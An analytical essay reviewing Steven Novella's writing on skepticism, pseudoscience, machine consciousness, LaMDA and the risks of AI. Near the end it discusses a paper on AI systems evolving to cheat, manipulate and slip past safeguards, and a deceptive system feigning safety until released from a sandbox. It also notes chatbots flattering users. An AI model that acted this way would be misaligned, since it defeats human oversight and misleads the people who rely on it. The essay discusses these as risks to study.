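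He also uses weak claims to teach general lessons. Supporters of the "electric universe", who believe that electromagnetism causes most of the effects in space that physicists attribute to gravity, began commenting on the blog. Novella responded by reviewing the warning signs of pseudoscience, according to *Archive for the 'Pseudoscience' Category*. The book lists such signs, including working backwards from a conclusion, complaining of persecution and claiming to be decades ahead of other scientists.

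Readers can apply these signs to other strange theories, but the signs are only a reason for suspicion, since someone with all the habits of a crank can still be right about a particular fact. Novella's posts are most convincing when he also answers the claim itself, as he did with Macrae on consensus.

Novella was already writing about humility on his blog ten years before the book. In *False Memories in the Courtroom and Elsewhere* (2008), he wrote that people put unjustified faith in memories, especially their own. That June he wrote that people who hear that a claim is a myth may remember the claim weeks later but forget that it was a myth, so skeptics can spread the beliefs they are trying to correct.

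### Are skeptics attacking the wrong targets?

In May 2016 Novella and his fellow organisers invited the science journalist John Horgan to speak at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism in New York. Horgan used the talk to attack his hosts' priorities. *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More* argued that organised skeptics had become a tribe, and that they criticised "soft targets" such as homeopathy and Bigfoot, whose believers ignored them, while neglecting "hard targets", meaning dubious or harmful claims by major scientists and institutions.

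Horgan's hard targets included string theory, psychiatric drugs and cancer screening. He said that for every woman whose life a mammogram extends, up to 33 receive unnecessary treatment. The hardest target was war, where he objected to the theory that humans evolved to fight in groups. He thought that the theory was wrong and that it encouraged people to believe war was inevitable.

In *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"*, Novella (2016) replied that Horgan was lecturing skeptics on subjects they had discussed for years. He linked to almost 40 articles on Science-Based Medicine about overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat disease that would never have harmed the patient. Several were about mammograms. The articles show that Novella's own group, at least, had not neglected the subject.

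Horgan then changed his charge in an update to his article, saying that Novella and David Gorski did criticize mainstream medicine but were more protective of it than of alternative medicine. A list of articles can't settle this, because it shows how often they wrote about overdiagnosis but not how harshly they criticized it. Harsher criticism of alternative medicine wouldn't by itself show a double standard, though. Horgan's own figures imply that mammograms extend some lives, so doctors have to weigh that benefit against the harm, while homeopathy has no comparable benefit. To show a double standard, Horgan would need cases where Novella accepted weaker evidence for a conventional treatment than he would for an alternative one.

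One of Horgan's examples was psychiatric drugs, which he believed made people sicker overall. He relied on the journalist Robert Whitaker, who had cited evidence that schizophrenia outcomes were worse with medication. Novella replied that the same evidence showed better outcomes. Psychiatrists had narrowed the definition of schizophrenia, so later figures looked worse because they included only the most severe cases. Horgan later treated Novella's dismissal as a sign of bias, but he would first have to show that Novella was wrong about the data.

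Novella gave two reasons for criticising soft targets. The first was that homeopathy is a multibillion-dollar industry that few people besides skeptics will challenge, which is a strong reply. The second was that simple pseudoscience provides a "teaching moment" that prepares people for harder subjects. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that learning to doubt Bigfoot makes someone better at judging a cancer test. The fake bomb detectors would have been a better example, because they show that dowsing, which seems harmless, can endanger soldiers who depend on it.

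Horgan had the stronger argument about genetics. He complained that scientists kept announcing single genes for complex traits such as homosexuality or religious belief. Novella called the single gene "a fiction of the media", though he allowed that some scientists oversimplify their work. In Scientific American's *Meta-Skepticism*, Horgan answered that the main promoter of both the "gay gene" and the "God gene" was Dean Hamer, a geneticist at the National Cancer Institute. Hamer does not represent the whole field, but his role shows that journalists did not invent the idea by themselves.

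Other skeptics also thought the complaint was old. Daniel Loxton, in Skeptic's *Bigfoot Versus the Quest for World Peace?* (2016), called it one of two standard criticisms of skeptics, the other being that they are closed-minded. Horgan replied that skeptics had debated their priorities and tribalism without resolving either.

Novella also rejected the idea that skeptics go easy on their own side. He said skeptics do examine what their celebrity scientists say, and that some criticize others for not doing it enough. He defended preaching to the choir as education. His tone is harder to defend. The book advises readers to answer the best version of an opponent's position, which Novella calls the principle of charity, but he replied to Horgan by writing that he did not have "the first clue" about scientific skepticism.

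On war, Novella argued that skeptics should work where they have expertise, which is mainly in pseudoscience and the groups that promote it. How to end war depends partly on values, and skeptics disagree about how much politics to mix with their skepticism. This is a reasonable answer to the demand that they campaign for peace. But whether humans evolved to make war is a scientific question, and skeptics can examine the evidence as they would for any other claim. Novella did so only briefly, saying that war probably has both biological and cultural causes, and that Horgan had claimed "overwhelming" evidence for a purely cultural origin but linked to just one article, about a narrow study of Japanese hunter-gatherers.

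## How artificial intelligence became a regular subject

Novella was writing about machine minds by March 2007, in NeuroLogica's first year and long before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. In these early posts he worked out what he thought a machine would need to be conscious. In 2022 he had an actual claim of machine consciousness to assess, made by an engineer at Google.

### Conscious machines in theory

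In *Digital Immortality*, a 2007 post on NeuroLogica Blog, Novella saw no scientific reason why a computer could not be conscious. He argued that it would have to do more than store the information in a brain. It would also have to process that information in a way that made consciousness emerge from many parts working together, none of which was conscious on its own.

Novella used this idea to work out how a person might move into a computer. Copying the brain's information would create a second mind that believed it was the first, and the original would still die. He proposed instead to connect an artificial brain to the living one as densely as the brain's two hemispheres connect to each other. Each hemisphere can stay awake without the other, yet together they produce one mind. The artificial part would slowly learn the patterns of the biological part and gradually take over more of the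 thinking, until the person would hardly notice the death of the original brain. He thought something like this might be possible late in this century or early in the next.

A reader asked whether such a machine could have emotions. In *More on Computers and Consciousness* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2007), Novella answered that it could if it duplicated what the brain does. News of a death, for example, would have to change the activity of circuits that affect mood and attention.

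The following year he turned to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. His NeuroLogica Blog post *An Upcoming Turing Test* (2008) previewed a contest between six chatbots. Some readers objected when he said that behaviour alone could not show whether a machine was conscious, and he replied in another post, *Artificial Consciousness* (2008). He compared a chatbot to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. He considered the cerebellum as complex as the cortex, but it isn't conscious, because consciousness depends on how a brain is wired. Chess programs likewise lack awareness, and they beat the best human players by a different method.

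Novella allowed for one exception, a program versatile enough to apply basic kinds of processing to new problems. If someone built one, he wrote, perhaps it would be conscious, but he didn't know. Chess programs and chatbots of the time each did one thing, while consciousness helps people deal with any new situation.

Novella paid less attention to the danger of AI. When Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about it, he predicted in *The Future Threat of AI* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2014) that their famous names would distract the media "for a day or two".

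### Is LaMDA sentient?

In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer, for breaking his confidentiality agreement. Lemoine believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he had released a transcript of a conversation with it. LaMDA was a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), a post on NeuroLogica Blog, Novella called the output impressive but argued that LaMDA wasn't aware of anything.

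Novella first noted that LaMDA only reacted. A waking human brain keeps itself active because deeper centres stimulate the cortex in an endless loop, and Novella considers a spontaneous inner life critical to sentience. LaMDA never interrupted to say it had been wondering about something. This is some evidence about how LaMDA worked, but a chatbot that runs only when someone sends it a message has no opportunity to interrupt, so the transcript alone can't show whether it had anything to say unprompted.

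Novella also pointed out that Google had built LaMDA to simulate conversation, so Lemoine would have to argue that sentience had emerged by accident. Novella did not think this absurd in principle, but he thought LaMDA lacked the power for human-level sentience and the kind of functions from which it might plausibly emerge. Evolution didn't aim at sentience either, so the builders' purpose proves little. Novella's case therefore depends on which functions sentience requires, and he specified only spontaneous activity.

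He also thought LaMDA's apparent feelings were too human to be convincing. If emotions had somehow emerged in a machine so unlike a brain, he would expect them to be strange. Quirks that made LaMDA seem less like a person would have impressed him more. He called the human-like emotions "powerful evidence" of mimicry.

A model trained on human writing would talk about loneliness and joy whether or not it felt anything, so such talk shouldn't persuade anyone that it is sentient. But a model with strange feelings might also describe them in human terms, because it had learned no others, which means the transcript is little evidence against sentience either.

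Novella attributed Lemoine's conviction to hyperactive agency detection, the human tendency to see a purposeful mind where there is none. Developers had spent decades trying to make software behave as if it had a mind, and had eventually succeeded. Lemoine's technical skill as an engineer did not protect him, because it gave him no special knowledge of psychology. Novella thought this explanation more likely than a hoax, much as he had come to think that most failed psychics fooled themselves. The explanation is plausible and makes Lemoine's conviction poor evidence that the software had a mind, but it does not show that the software lacked one, since people who see minds too readily will sometimes be right.

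### His own objections, and today's agents

Novella raised three objections to his own argument, one of which was that a machine's mind might differ from a human one, making human standards unfair. He compared this to a defence of facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of a disabled person who seems to type messages. Supporters explain away contrary evidence by saying that the person thinks and communicates differently. As Novella suggests, an excuse that fits every failure is worthless, but he relies on the same idea when he says that real machine emotions would be unlike ours. If machine minds would probably be strange, the lack of a human trait such as constant mental activity is weaker evidence that a machine has no mind.

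Novella also admitted that programmers could read his list and add spontaneity and odd emotions to the next version. He concluded that a Turing test could never be enough, because narrow AI, his term for systems with a specific function but no general intelligence or self-awareness, might eventually simulate a person perfectly. Engineers who understood how a system worked might still know that it wasn't sentient. But the third difficulty was that modern systems largely train themselves, and their builders increasingly can't see how they reach their answers. He expected that people would one day be unable to tell whether a system they faced was sentient.

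AI agents now challenge the first part of his argument. They can work for hours on a single instruction, choosing their own steps and changing plans when something fails. They can also stop to ask a question that nobody prompted. In their outward behaviour, then, agents pass much of the test that LaMDA failed. They don't clearly pass the deeper test, because someone still starts the task and ordinary software keeps the model going by feeding its output back to it. Novella's argument leaves open whether that loop resembles the brain's in the way that matters.

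Another problem with the test is that showing spontaneity barely helps a machine's case, though lacking it counts against the machine, because Novella believes that developers can fake it. His question from 2008 is harder to dismiss, because large language models write software, discuss medicine and solve unfamiliar problems, and so look far more like his versatile program than like a chess engine.

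He doesn't appear to have applied either test to agents. In *New Study on AI Clinical Decision-Making* (Science-Based Medicine, April 2026), he wrote that large language models "are not actually sentient" and have no genuine understanding. His evidence was that they invent facts, contradict themselves and forget instructions. This fits badly with his older view that behaviour can't settle whether a machine has a mind, which should apply to confused answers as much as to fluent ones. People with poor memories contradict themselves too. The errors are much better evidence about whether doctors should rely on these models.

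### From snake oil to slop

After 2022 Novella wrote more about how people use AI. In 2022 he and his co-hosts published *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, which includes AI among the technologies likely to shape the coming decades. That October, NeuroLogica Blog's *AI Snake oil* warned that sellers would use AI to make old pseudoscience look respectable. His main example was software that judges job applicants. He argued that a better algorithm wouldn't help, because nobody can read a personality from a photograph or handwriting. He treated bias differently, because engineers could train a system to find and filter out some of it.

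Science-Based Medicine was covering artificial intelligence regularly by then. Its "artificial intelligence" tag lists six posts from 2023, three from 2024 and one from 2025, and its "AI" tag adds five from 2026, up to late October. Novella wrote at least four of those five. The yearly count hasn't risen steadily, though tags are a rough measure of coverage.

His worries in 2023 were fairly mild. NeuroLogica Blog's *Using AI for Neuroforecasting* (2023) discussed a study in which researchers recorded listeners' physiological responses to songs and tried to predict the hits. A simple statistical model identified hits with 69 percent accuracy, and a machine-learning model reached 97 percent. Novella pointed out that the 97 percent figure came from synthetic data, so the method still had to be tested on real hits. He feared that marketers would use such tools to give people only what they already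 liked, which he thought might disrupt their lives more than cyberterrorism or runaway AI.

By July 2025 he was more worried about carelessness. In his NeuroLogica Blog post *The Real Risk of AI* (2025), he took a position between those who thought AI was all hype and those who thought it a miracle. He accepted that it was speeding up research, doing in hours or days what had taken weeks or months, but he said companies were releasing it before they had tested it or trained their staff. He had spent ten days trying to move a phone number between accounts, and he blamed a rushed AI system that the company's own representatives couldn't override, though this was an anecdote and he relied on unnamed insiders for the cause. A better example was a US government health report that cited studies that did not exist. He thought someone had almost certainly used AI to write parts of it and nobody had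 checked.

He returned to the subject three weeks later in NeuroLogica Blog's *What To Do About AI Slop* (2025), after high-school students asked him how to recognise fabricated media. He told them that any clue, such as a hand with six fingers, would soon be out of date. He advised people to trace a claim to its source and look for evidence against it, especially if they want it to be true. He wrote that pictures and video would no longer prove anything by themselves, and that this would make it easier to deny real evidence.

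Novella didn't think individuals could manage this alone. He supported requiring AI companies to mark generated content, banning some kinds of it and giving people rights over their own image. He was less sure how to filter misinformation, since somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation. But he thought it was an open question whether democracy could survive if voters couldn't find reliable information.

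### AI in the clinic

Novella has taught medicine for 30 years and draws on his profession in his medical posts. In April 2026 he discussed a study that tested language models on 29 written cases, following each from the first symptoms to a treatment plan. Overall scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Every model failed more than 80 percent of the time at the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, but less than 40 percent of the time at the final diagnosis.

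That gap supports his view that the models had the most trouble when information was incomplete. He added that real patients are messier than written cases, because whoever writes the case has already picked out what matters. He rated the models barely competent, roughly the level of a doctor finishing an internship, who can handle perhaps 95 percent of cases. But the results concern particular models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly two years old when he wrote. Models have improved too quickly for those scores to show what AI can do in a clinic now.

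Novella's advice, which depends less on the scores, is that a clinician should stay in charge and use AI to fill gaps in knowledge, such as a rare disease or the exact effect of a test result on the odds of a diagnosis. He guesses that the best doctors will improve and mediocre ones will get worse as they approve whatever the machine suggests. In September 2026 he also asked how AI might affect doctors' moral reasoning.

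In August 2026, on Science-Based Medicine, Novella described what he calls the oracle problem, in which people treat a chatbot as an unquestionable authority. Chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, so a person can become more confident in a belief without gaining better evidence for it. Dana Ullman, a promoter of homeopathy, had challenged him to debate ChatGPT on whether homeopathic doses could have biological effects.

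Novella put his own questions to ChatGPT and received the answer that no homeopathic remedy had convincing, reproducible evidence for any condition, and that tiny numbers of molecules can have effects but most high dilutions contain none. He suspected that Ullman's prompts had produced more favourable answers. He may be right, but his own prompts could have biased the answers in his favour too, since each man received roughly what he expected. A fairer test would put identical, neutral questions to the chatbot from new accounts. Novella's case against homeopathy rests on clinical trials and chemistry, so it doesn't depend on ChatGPT's answers.

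### Mythos, evolving AI and regulation

In spring 2026 Novella began to write about much larger dangers. *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (NeuroLogica Blog, 16 April 2026) concerned Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It had found some that people had missed for years. Volunteers with little money maintain much of the code the internet depends on. Anthropic estimated that competitors would catch up in 12 to 18 months.

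Under a plan called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to about 40 companies, including competitors, so they could find and fix flaws first. Novella hoped it would turn out like Y2K, the computer date problem that caused little damage in 2000 because programmers had fixed so much beforehand.

The comparison to Y2K holds only if the flaws are repaired in time, as they were then. Anthropic estimates that competitors will need until at least April 2027 to catch up. It also committed some money to the project, especially for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. But finding flaws faster doesn't help much if the volunteers who maintain that code can't keep up with the repairs.

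Two weeks after the Mythos post, NeuroLogica Blog's *Evolving AI* (2026) discussed a paper in the journal *PNAS* about AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. In one version, programmers choose which systems reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. In the more dangerous version, the systems vary and compete without outside control. Those that copy themselves best become more common, even if they do so by cheating or manipulation. Any safeguard then acts like an antibiotic, because it removes the systems it can stop and leaves the ones that can get around it. Software could adapt faster than bacteria because it could test billions of changes and design useful ones instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

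The paper recommended running such systems only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world, until people understood them. Novella asked whether a deceptive system might pretend to be safe until someone released it. His worry also applies to the version that programmers control, because keeping the systems that pass a safety test may select for skill at passing tests rather than for safety. He presented this as a worst case to prepare for and had no evidence of how likely it was.

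Novella wrote that evolving systems could lie and cheat without understanding the larger picture, and might surpass human intelligence in some ways while remaining "short of true sentience". He can therefore deny that chatbots have minds and still take the dangers of AI seriously. In the same post he rejected both the claim that AI is "all hype" and the reassurances of technology executives. He argued that hyped technologies usually take longer than their promoters say, but may exceed their promises in the long run. This is a sensible warning against dismissing AI, though many hyped products have failed.

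His view of regulation has shifted as well. In 2023 he thought highly restrictive laws were probably unnecessary and would do more harm than good. By April 2026 he complained that the US government would not regulate AI and was trying to stop the states from doing so. He gave Anthropic credit for acting responsibly with Mythos, but wrote that people should not rely on the "noblesse oblige of tech CEOs", since the next company to build such a tool might have fewer scruples.

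He wanted developers to build security and ethical limits into new products. He also wanted international standards that included China, which he compared to agreements on nuclear weapons. He didn't say how strict the rules should be or who would enforce them. Enforcement would be harder than the nuclear comparison implies, because inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but anyone who steals a model can copy it in secret.
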